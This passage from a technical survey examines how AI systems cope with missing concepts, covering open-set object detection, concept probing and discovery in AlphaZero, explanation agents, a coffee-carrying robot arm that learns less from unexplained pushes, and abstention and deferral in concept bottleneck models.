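Lv and colleagues use this division to explain why detectors mistake unknown objects for known ones. If the only known categories are people and cats, a detector can tell them apart by the number of legs. A horse has four legs, so the detector labels it a cat. Discriminative concepts such as leg count work well for the known categories, but they don't establish whether an object has the other features of a cat.

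The shared concepts provide that check. A real cat should show all the shared concepts that apply to cats, while a horse should show only some of them. The detector therefore multiplies the initial probability of each category by a factor based on the shared concepts:

corrected probability = initial probability × (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_n)^(η/n)

Here c₁ to c_n are the object's scores for the category's n shared concepts, and η sets the strength of the correction. For example, a horse might have an initial "cat" probability of 0.8 and score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four shared concepts that apply to cats. If η is 1, the correction factor is 0.36, so the probability falls to 0.29. A cat with the same initial probability and a score of 0.9 for all four concepts would end at 0.72.

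In one benchmark task with 20 known categories, the detector had to find objects from 60 unknown ones. It marked 50.1% of these objects as unknown, compared with 42.9% for the best earlier method. Adding the shared concepts raised the detector's percentage the most, from 23.3% to 45.4%. The correction for partial matches reduced the number of unknown objects labelled as known from 6,264 to 3,648, but barely changed the share of unknown objects found.

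The detector found fewer unknown objects in a second benchmark, where the unknown categories belong to different broad groups from the known ones. In that benchmark's first task, it found 34.7% of them. Lv and colleagues say this is because these objects share fewer concepts with the known categories. The method is therefore better suited to unknown objects with mostly familiar properties, such as a zebra, than to those with mostly unfamiliar ones.

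The detector's concepts also go beyond a fixed human vocabulary. A language model wrote 100 of the shared concepts, and the detector learned 50 unnamed ones to represent what those 100 left out. When an unnamed concept triggers an alarm, an overseer still has to work out what it means.

### What a vision-language model recognises

A *vision-language model* can score how well a picture matches almost any phrase. A category can be missing from a particular list of labels and still be familiar to such a model. For example, a model asked to sort pictures of cats and dogs may also recognise a zebra from its earlier training on captioned images.

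*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition directly with OODConceptBench, a benchmark of 30,752 pictures, each paired with a phrase for the concept it is meant to show. The 560 original phrases are divided equally among seven groups, including fictional things, culturally specific things, fine textures and unusual viewpoints. A harder subset contains 14,285 pictures that a CLIP model released in 2021 matched only weakly to their phrases.

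Different models produce similarity scores on different scales, so each needs its own threshold. Luo and colleagues set it in four steps:

1. Take 2,000 reference pictures from four standard datasets, such as handwritten digits and pets.
2. Have the model compare each picture with all 553 phrases that still have pictures in the benchmark, and keep the highest similarity score.
3. Sort the 2,000 highest scores from smallest to largest.
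4. Use the 1,901st as the threshold.

The position is 2,001 × 0.95, rounded up to a whole number. If a new picture comes from the same population as the reference pictures, the probability that its best match exceeds the threshold is at most 100/2,001, just under 5%. The model "recognises" the concept in a benchmark picture if the picture's similarity to its own phrase exceeds the threshold.

None of the 37 models recognised more than 79.8% of the concepts in the full set or 59.6% in the harder subset. All of them did worse on the harder subset, partly because of how Luo and colleagues chose its pictures, although they used only one model to choose them. Average recognition on the harder subset ranged from 24.6% for fine textures to 68.9% for fictional things.

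Newer models weren't always better. Average recognition on the harder subset was 48.4% for models released in 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, recognition fell in five of the seven groups. But the 2024 models are three versions of one system and the 2025 models are four versions of another, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress in general. The benchmark includes no models from 2026.

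The researchers also ran a conventional open-set test on the same pictures. With pets as the familiar categories, the AUROC was 0.830 for the full benchmark and 0.831 for the harder subset, so the test did not detect the large difference in recognition between them. With CIFAR-100's everyday objects and animals as the familiar categories, the AUROC was about 0.40 for both sets. The benchmark pictures therefore tended to score as less familiar than the pet pictures but more familiar than the CIFAR-100 pictures.

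A score below the threshold doesn't prove that a model lacks a concept. A picture's own phrase could be its best match out of all 553 and still score below the threshold. Some failures may also come from an unusual viewpoint or setting rather than an unfamiliar concept. The test is most useful for a developer who already suspects a particular gap, because someone has to choose the concept before testing it. For example, a developer could collect pictures of snares and check whether the model recognises "a wire snare".

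### Why the snare is hard to detect

None of these methods detects a missing concept directly. If two pictures have the same concept scores, any detector that uses only those scores must treat them the same way. The rule learner therefore can't distinguish a snared horse from an ordinary one unless the snare changes the score for a listed concept. A detector that uses the whole picture might flag the snare, but its alarm would look the same as one caused by a wet lens.

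A more direct test would take the earlier comparison, between a model that sees only the true concept values c and one that also sees the full input x, and apply it to a single input. If the correct answer is y, the extra information from the full input is

log₂ [p(y|x,c) / p(y|c)]

The average of this quantity over all inputs is I(Y;X|C), the measure of incompleteness defined at the start. For a clip of an alder flycatcher, body features alone might give the correct species a probability of 0.5, and adding the song might raise it to 1. The full input then contributes 1 bit of information about the species that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

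The test needs the correct answer, so it works for past cases but not for new ones. With a new input, a developer can only check whether the two models disagree. This check only helps if the model with the full input has already learned what the extra property means. It can learn about birdsong from labelled clips, but no training picture in the wildlife park shows a snare, so both models could wrongly agree that the horse doesn't need a vet.

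## Testing for concepts that people do not have

In the wildlife park example, the model lacks the concept of a snare, which people have. A model can also use a property that no person could name or recognise. People can't put such a concept on a list in advance, so to test for one, researchers have to start from what the model represents and check whether human concepts can express it.

Testing for concepts that people do not have is hard with most models, because they learned from human text or human labels and absorbed human concepts from them. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is a clearer case. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games as examples, and it plays better than any person. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win, and a search uses these estimates to explore continuations before choosing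 a move.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network's activations. They took some concepts, such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility and king safety, from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with handwritten evaluation rules. They added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. Each concept is a short program that computes a value from a position, so nobody had to label positions.

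For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the activations from up to 100,000 positions in human games, then tested it on 30,000 others. They scored probes for numerical concepts by r², the fraction of the variance in the concept's value that the probe explained. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0. They repeated this for every layer and at many points in training, and compared the results with probes on the raw input and on an untrained network.

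Many concepts were predictable. In a longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation was above 0.75 at the tenth layer after 64,000 of the million training steps. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were barely predictable. The probes could each use only a few activations, which may have lowered the scores of concepts that involve many pieces.

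McGrath and colleagues also tested how human concepts relate to the network's evaluation v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w_n c_n + b)

where c₁ to c_n are the concept values, w₁ to w_n are fitted weights, b is a constant and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the concepts were just the differences in piece counts, the weights approached the piece values that chess books teach. With six broader concepts from Stockfish, material mattered first, and king safety, threats and mobility gained weight later in training.

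The weights show which concepts help to predict the evaluation, but not how much of it the concepts leave unexplained. Measuring that would require testing the fit on new positions, for example with a completeness score that uses the network's own evaluation as the target.

Other results suggest that the concepts left much of the network unexplained. Stockfish's concept of threats was easiest to predict from early layers and much harder to predict from later ones. McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any human concepts, which gave 720 patterns. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers and concluded that their concepts covered only the earlier part of the network.

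The probes' errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation had the largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges of pieces, so its evaluation formula doesn't have to account for such a capture, but AlphaZero's network apparently does. A concept that any chess player knows therefore explained these errors.

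### Why successful probes don't show coverage

A probe predicts a concept from the network's state, but coverage requires that the concepts account for the state, or at least for the part that affects the answer. Suppose a state records 1,000 independent yes-or-no properties and people have names for only 100 of them. Probes for those 100 could all be perfectly accurate, but the 100 named concepts would not account for the other 900 properties.

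A failed probe is only weak evidence that a network uses concepts people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a different chess model, which chooses moves without searching, for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. Their best type of probe was about 80–85% accurate in the early layers but typically only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18, and they describe the later layers as "alien".

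There are more ordinary explanations. McGrath and colleagues point out that a network may use a concept in an early layer and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The accuracy of the best type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. The drop could mean that the model's grasp of the concepts depends on familiar positions, or that the probes' ability to detect them does.

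### Extracting concepts without a human list

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero directly for concepts. To find ones the network had learned late in training, they looked for positions where the final version and a slightly weaker one chose different moves. They found 3,974 such positions in 1,308 simulated games, according to an earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

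They represent a concept as a direction v in a layer's activations, and find it in three steps:

1. Run AlphaZero's search on a position. Record the line of play it prefers and a clearly worse line that it considered.
2. Feed the positions along both lines into the network. Call the activations after t moves z⁺_t for the preferred line and z⁻_t for the worse one.
3. Find the v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t at every step t.

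If the activations at one step are (5, 2) in the preferred line and (3, 2) in the worse line, the direction (1, 0) satisfies the inequality, because 5 is greater than 3. Keeping the sum small leaves most entries of v at zero, so the concept depends on few activations. An all-zero v would satisfy every inequality, so the calculation also needs a rule to exclude it, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something. Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off later, so fewer directions fit by accident.

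The approach was checked on concepts that people already have. In layer 19, the inequalities held for 99% of new test cases when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, 92% when it was a strategic theme from a set of chess puzzles, and 76% when it was one of Stockfish's concepts.

### Comparing human games with AlphaZero's

To decide which layers might contain new concepts, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. They then computed the *rank* of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe the set.

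| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, which belongs to the part of the network that chooses moves. The inputs from the two sets of games have nearly equal rank, so Schut and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't simply come from AlphaZero's games containing more varied positions. They take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games.

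However, even when the input ranks are equal, some of AlphaZero's extra directions could be unusual combinations of familiar features rather than concepts that people lack. Suppose the input has two yes-or-no features, and a later layer also records whether both are present. Two positions with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in the later layer, so the rank is 2 in both places. Adding a third position with both features leaves the input rank at 2, but the later layer now also contains (1, 1, 1), so its rank rises to 3. The extra direction represents "both features at once", which anyone who knows the two features can express.

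The rank also counts directions without identifying them, so Schut and colleagues needed a separate measure for individual concepts. Their *novelty score* tests whether a concept's direction is easier to rebuild from human games or from AlphaZero's. For each set of games, they compute the k directions that best summarise the activations, called a *basis*. They then find the weighted sum of those directions that comes closest to v:

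novelty = min_β |v − Σ βᵢhᵢ|² − min_γ |v − Σ γᵢaᵢ|²

Here h₁ to h_k are the basis directions from human games, a₁ to a_k are those from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights. The first term is the error with the human basis and the second is the error with AlphaZero's. A positive score means AlphaZero's basis gives the smaller error.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and k is 1. The human basis is the direction (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0.6, 0.8). Here are the scores for three possible concepts:

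| Concept v | Error, human basis | Error, AlphaZero's basis | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The human basis cannot rebuild any part of the concept (0, 1), so its error is 1. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64), which leaves an error of 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. The concept (0, 1) scores as high as (0.6, 0.8), although AlphaZero's basis rebuilds only (0.6, 0.8) exactly.

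The score also depends on k. The second activation may also vary in human games, but less than the first. With k = 2, the human basis would then include (0, 1) and could rebuild all three concepts. A positive score at one value of k may therefore mean only that a concept is less prominent in human games. Schut and colleagues guard against this by accepting a concept only if AlphaZero's basis has the smaller error at every k they try.

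### Teaching a weaker network

Before applying the novelty score, Schut and colleagues discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another network. For each concept, they collected *prototypes*, positions where the concept's direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The other network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others.

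In the examples shown, students learned much more from a concept's prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Passing the first of these filters shows that a concept is useful to a weaker network, but not that people lack it.

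### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players, all current or former holders of a world championship title. They taught with puzzles taken from the prototypes, so they didn't have to coin words for the concepts. They asked each player to spend two hours solving puzzles, an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions and two hours solving new puzzles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes didn't give a wrong reason for it.

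| Grandmaster | Solved before training | During training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | Studied solutions, no score | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | Studied solutions, no score | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | Studied solutions, no score | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | Studied solutions, no score | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

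Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. If one counts only the direction of the ten changes, chance alone would produce eight or more rises about 5% of the time.

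Even a real improvement might not come from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to this. They also say puzzle difficulty varied, and they call the study a proof of concept. The student networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. A fairer test would train some players on one concept and test them on another.

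At least one of the players was also familiar with AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues name Vladimir Kramnik among the participants, and he had co-authored the study by McGrath and colleagues.

### Does a high novelty score mean that people lack the concept?

The grandmasters could already solve a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching. One concept involved improving the position of one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which later makes it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen. Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but that what follows from it is new. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles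 to solving two of four. That seems more like learning when to combine known ideas than acquiring an idea that human concepts can't express.

The novelty score can't settle this because it doesn't measure what people understand. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games. Human games contain only the moves that people chose, and a player can understand a move and still reject it. In one puzzle, AlphaZero played a move that forced a draw. The grandmaster understood it but called it "practically definitely a wrong move", since a human opponent might still have made a mistake. Such moves will be rare in human games even if every grandmaster understands them.

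The score also tends to favour AlphaZero's basis, because each concept's direction comes from AlphaZero's own lines of play. One could measure this bias by using the same lines to extract concepts that people certainly have, then checking how many count as novel.

Another weakness is that the basis is linear. The network might represent a safe king along one direction in the blocked positions common in human games and along another in the open positions that AlphaZero prefers. The second direction could then score as novel, even though people would recognise a safe king in both kinds of position.

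A more direct test would try to predict the new concept from named human ones and measure how much they leave unexplained. Schut and colleagues did part of this by using regressions to draw a graph of links between concepts. The concept with the bishop retreat was linked to "space" and "recapture". But the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link is weak evidence that two concepts are related. The graph also doesn't show how much of a new concept the human ones explain together.

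Any result also depends on which version of the machine researchers examine and when they collect the human games. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. In reply to a common opening, two versions strongly preferred the Berlin defence, and the other two preferred an older alternative. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior and came to appreciate it only relatively recently. People also learn from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Go players improved by abandoning traditional strategies after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat a top professional. A concept missing from older human games may therefore be present in newer ones.

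## Signalling a gap, learning less and deferring to a person

A system in use has to respond as soon as it meets a case that its concept vocabulary doesn't cover. Researchers have built systems that report the gap, learn less from input they can't explain, or pass the case to a person. All three responses depend on detecting that the listed concepts fit the case badly, so they can fail when an irrelevant concept happens to fit well.

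### Explaining a failed plan in the user's words

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built an agent that explains why it didn't follow a plan the user prefers. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character climbs through rooms full of traps. The agent plans to climb down, jump over a skull and fetch a key. A user asks why the character doesn't walk left instead of jumping. The agent's simulator shows that walking left kills the character, but its internal state is a string of computer memory that the user can't interpret.

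The agent therefore has to explain the failure with concepts the user already has, such as "holding the key". A small classifier for each concept detects whether that concept is present in a given game state. The agent also adds each concept's opposite, such as "not holding the key", to the list.

It looks for a *precondition*, a concept that must be present for the action to work and was absent when it failed:

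1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the action failed.
2. Sample a nearby state by taking random steps from a state in one of the two plans.
3. If the action works there, strike out every listed concept that is absent in that state too, since the action evidently doesn't require it.
4. If no concept is left, report that the vocabulary is incomplete. Otherwise, go back to step 2 until the sampling budget runs out, then give a surviving concept as the explanation.

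Here is a made-up search for the reason that walking left failed:

| State | On the top platform | Holding the key | No skull to the left | Concepts still listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking left fails | No | No | No | All three |
| Walking left works | Yes | No | Yes | Top platform, no skull |
| Walking left works | No | No | Yes | No skull |

The agent can now tell the user that walking left failed because there was a skull to the left. If the vocabulary had no concept for the skull, the second success would have emptied the list, and the agent would have reported a gap.

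The agent uses a similar search to explain why a plan that works costs too much. In a modified version of the game, the user suggests attacking the skull. The agent looks for concepts that set a minimum cost for each action, such as "attacking with a skull to the left costs at least 500". It starts with one concept per action and allows more until the minimum costs add up to more than 20, the cost of its own plan. If the total is still not above 20 when the agent can use the whole list of concepts, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

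An empty list doesn't always mean that a concept is missing. If a door opens for a character who holds either a key or a sword, the search eliminates both concepts because neither is present in every success. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the agent can add compound concepts such as "holding a key or a sword", built from the existing classifiers, without asking the user for anything.

Classifier errors can also empty the list. A classifier that misses the true precondition 1% of the time has a 63% chance of missing it at least once in 100 successes, and a single miss removes the precondition from the list. Sreedharan and colleagues saw such false alarms with their less accurate classifiers, so they replaced the strict rule with probabilities.

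### How much confidence an explanation deserves

The probabilistic version starts with a probability π that the action requires a given concept and updates it after each success. If the action does require the concept, it will be present every time. If not, they assume it appears in successful states as often as in all states, a share r. With perfect classifiers, applying their update to n successes that all contain the concept gives

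P(required) = π / (π + (1 − π)rⁿ)

If π is 0.5 and the concept is present in 20% of all states, one success raises the probability to 0.83. If the concept is present in 95% of states, one success raises the probability only to 0.51, and 20 raise it to 0.74. When classifiers make errors, a success without the concept lowers the probability but doesn't rule the concept out. The agent drops a concept only when its probability falls below 0.01.

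Sreedharan and colleagues tested four failed plans from Montezuma's Revenge, with ten concepts and their opposites for each screen. The search found the right precondition every time. However, its average confidence was 0.86 for one failure and only about 0.5 for the other three, all on the same screen, because the correct concepts there were so common. The agent is meant to withhold explanations below a confidence threshold, but a threshold of 0.9 would have blocked all four correct explanations.

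They also tested two versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using concepts students suggested after playing. The search again found the expected explanations. The required concept was on the list in all these experiments, so the results don't show how often the agent would notice that a concept was missing.

The user studies tested whether people find the explanations useful. Of 20 students, 19 preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action failed. For the explanations about cost, 16 of 20 preferred the version with concepts according to the main text, but only 14 according to the appendix. If 14 is correct, chance alone would produce a count of 14 or more about 6% of the time.

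In another study, students played a Sokoban puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Whenever they broke this rule, 23 of them saw an explanation in concepts, and 25 saw a picture that highlighted the parts of the screen an AI player would attend to. The concept group finished in 44 seconds on average, and the picture group in 134. None of the studies tested how people respond when the agent reports that its vocabulary is incomplete.

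### A robot arm that learns less from a puzzling push

A robot that learns from people can misinterpret them if they care about something it has no concept for. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. Its model describes a path by three features: how efficient the movement is, how far the cup is from the table and how close it comes to a laptop. A person may guide the arm to keep the coffee away from their body, but distance from the body is not one of those features. An ordinary learning method will still explain the path using those three features.

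Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well any combination of its features explains what the person did. Let Φ(x) be the features of path x, and let θ say how much the person cares about each. The robot assumes that people tend to choose paths with a low cost θ·Φ(x):

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′))

The sum runs over the possible paths x′. The number β sets how closely people's choices follow the cost. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the lowest-cost path. Most earlier methods fix β in advance, but this robot estimates β together with θ and uses the estimate as its *situational confidence*. If β is low for every possible θ, none of the robot's features explains the person's behaviour well.

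Suppose the only feature is the height of the cup, and the person can choose a path at height 0, 1 or 2. These are the probabilities for someone who wants the cup low:

| β | Chooses the low path | Chooses the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

If the person chooses the low path, a high β fits best. If they choose the middle path or want the cup high, β = 0 fits best, and the robot should conclude that height doesn't explain the choice.

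This calculation is too slow when a person pushes the arm while it is moving, so the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the person's push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here k is the number of joints and λ is how much people dislike effort. Suppose an arm has seven joints, λ = 1 and |u|² = 10. If |u*|² is 9, the push was an efficient way to change the known features and β is 3.5. If |u*|² is 3, most of the effort went into something else and β is 0.5.

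From pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot has learned which values of β usually mean that its features explain a push. It uses this to compute a probability w that they explain the current one, and then updates θ:

new θ = old θ − αw × (features after the push − features before)

The step size α sets how fast the robot learns. An ordinary method acts as if w were always 1. If w is 0.1, this robot changes θ only a tenth as much.

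### What the arm learned from people

In the first experiments, 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, a known feature, the robot had high confidence in the right preference for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their body, its confidence was correctly low for every θ.

The robot's confidence was sometimes low even when it knew the relevant feature. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the optimal path drops to the table at once and stays there. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor fit. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right preference with reasonably high confidence.

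Another 12 people then corrected the moving arm by pushing it. In two tasks they had to lower a cup that the arm carried too high, and in two others straighten a tilted cup. For each kind of correction, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The new method ended about as close to the desired path as a method with a fixed β when the robot had the feature, and significantly closer when it didn't.

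Participants noticed that the robot made fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Learning less helps a robot avoid learning the wrong thing, but a robot with no feature for tilt still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

Later work has robots ask questions instead of just ignoring what they can't explain. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot uses how much features vary across demonstrations to infer which ones a person paid little attention to, then asks about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also directs its questions at features the person's input left unclear. Both methods choose from a given set of features, so neither would ask about tilt if it weren't in the set.

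### Abstaining, and what the accuracy guarantee covers

When a classifier is uncertain, it can *abstain*, which means it passes the case to a person instead of answering. *Coverage* is the share of cases the classifier answers, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those cases. A classifier that answers 80 of 100 cases and gets 76 right has a coverage of 80% and a selective accuracy of 95%.

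*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) adds abstention to concept bottleneck models for yes-or-no questions. The model answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − τ, answers "no" if it is below τ, and abstains in between. If the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of cases given a probability of 0.9 are "yes", then selective accuracy, the accuracy on the cases the model answers, is at least 1 − τ.

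The model computes the probability by averaging the predictor's output over every combination of concept values, weighting each combination by the probability the concept detectors assign to it. This assumes that the input adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known, which is the definition of a complete vocabulary.

When a concept is missing, the model may still abstain where it should. Without sound, body features give alder flycatcher and willow flycatcher a probability of 0.5 each, so the model passes both birds to a person. In the earlier example, however, song determines the species and beak shape predicts it 90% of the time. With τ = 0.15, the model answers every case and is right 90% of the time, above the guaranteed 85%, but it is wrong about every hook-beaked bird with a clear song. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so it can hold even when a missing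 concept concentrates the errors in one group.

When the model abstains, it can ask a person to confirm individual concepts instead of taking over the whole case. Joren and colleagues choose the concepts that are most likely to settle the answer:

gain = q(1 − q) × (f₁ − f₀)²

Here q is the probability that the concept is present, f₁ is the probability of "yes" if the person finds it present, and f₀ is the probability of "yes" if the person finds it absent. If f₁ is 0.9 and f₀ is 0.3, the gain is 0.09 when q is 0.5 but only 0.017 when q is 0.95, because the person would then probably just agree with the model.

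The benefit varied widely between tasks. At τ = 0.05, with a confirmation budget of 20%, coverage rose from 4% to 53% on images of possible melanomas. On a broader skin-cancer task with the same 17 concepts, coverage stayed at zero. Joren and colleagues warn that an ordinary classifier that abstains may do better when the concepts leave out a lot. They also expect abstention to sometimes widen differences in coverage or accuracy between groups of people.

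### Work saved on Sudoku boards

Coverage doesn't include the time people spend confirming concepts. In their Sudoku benchmark, where a model decides whether a completed board is valid, Skirzyński and colleagues subtract that time:

work saved = coverage − average share of concepts that people check per board

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 boards. A person checks three of the 27 concepts on each of the other 20, which lets the model answer four more. Coverage rises to 84%. The checks take 0.20 × 3/27, or about 2%, of the work of checking every concept on every board, and subtracting this from coverage puts the work saved at about 82%. If someone checks all 27 concepts on a board and the model still abstains, that board counts as −1, because the person has done all the checking and still has to decide the case.

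The models had to reach a selective accuracy of 99%. The table shows the work saved on clear images, depending on how many concepts people could check on each board that the model had deferred:

| Model | None | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| Concept embedding model | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
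| Energy-based bottleneck model | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% |
| Black box | 2.6% | – | – |

The black box saved almost no work, probably because it had to learn the whole rule at once and was rarely confident enough to answer. Results for some of the concept models varied a lot between training runs. When every concept was checked, only the concept embedding model saved significantly more work than it did with no checks.

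In the other three concept models, between 38% and 49% of deferred boards stayed deferred after people checked every concept. The Sudoku vocabulary is complete, so a missing concept can't be the reason. The models' predictors gave uncertain predictions for invalid boards that break only a few of the 27 rules. Continued deferral after a full check therefore doesn't by itself show that a concept is missing.

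On blurrier images, each concept detector was only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. Without any checks, the standard model's saved work fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.

### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Deferral is only useful if the person is likely to do better than the system. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models that can defer any single concept, the final answer or both. Each deferral has a cost λ. In effect, the model should defer when

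λ + the person's chance of error < the model's chance of error

If λ is 0.10 and the person is wrong 15% of the time, the model should defer only when its own chance of error is above 25%.

They tested an incomplete vocabulary on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 16 concepts that can't separate deer from cats. People's concept labels were perfect in this experiment, but their final answers came from real annotators and included mistakes. When deferral was free, the model had these accuracies:

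| What the model could defer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concepts only | 90.7% |
| Final answers only | 91.9% |
| Both | 98.4% |

Perfect values for the listed concepts were not enough to distinguish a deer from a cat, but a person who looked at the photograph usually could. The model that could defer both answered about 82% of the photographs itself. When λ rose to 0.5, its accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the 87.8% of a black box that could also defer.

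The model uses only the concepts to decide whether to defer the final answer to a person. It can learn to defer every animal whose concepts look like those of a deer or a cat, because it often gets such animals wrong in the training data. But it can't single out a snared horse whose listed concepts match those of a healthy one.

Pugnana and colleagues simulated people who make mistakes about concepts in their tests on CUB. There, letting the model defer concepts did no better than letting it defer only final answers. Deferring concepts could still help with individual pictures. In one, grass hid part of a sparrow, and the model deferred five of the 112 concepts. People's answers to those five corrected its prediction of the species.

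*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that corrections by real participants often made the concepts more accurate but mostly didn't improve the final answers. *DeCoDe* (2025) criticises deferral methods that treat people as a safe fallback, because people's accuracy varies with their expertise and familiarity with the task.

A model can also allow for mistakes in a person's answers, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does by building the person's error rate into each correction. When 20% of the answers about CUB birds were wrong, its model scored 93.7 on a summary measure of performance under corrections, compared with at most 84.0 for other models, but the same adjustment made some of those other models worse. The adjustment also deals only with wrong answers about listed concepts, so it can't make up for a missing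 concept.

### False fit

A system may not report a gap if an irrelevant concept happens to explain the data. Suppose the agent in Montezuma's Revenge lacks the concept that explains a failure, but has another concept that was absent when the action failed and is present in 95% of successful states. The search will keep this concept through 20 independent successes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and through 100 with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. While the search keeps it, the agent offers it as the explanation and doesn't report a gap.

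A long vocabulary makes this more likely. If there are 100 irrelevant concepts, each present in 95% of states independently of the others, then on average five will be absent when the action fails. The chance that at least one becomes a false explanation is about 84% after 20 successes and about 3% after 100 successes. The agent may need more samples in practice, because states from the same random walk resemble one another and provide less evidence than independent ones.

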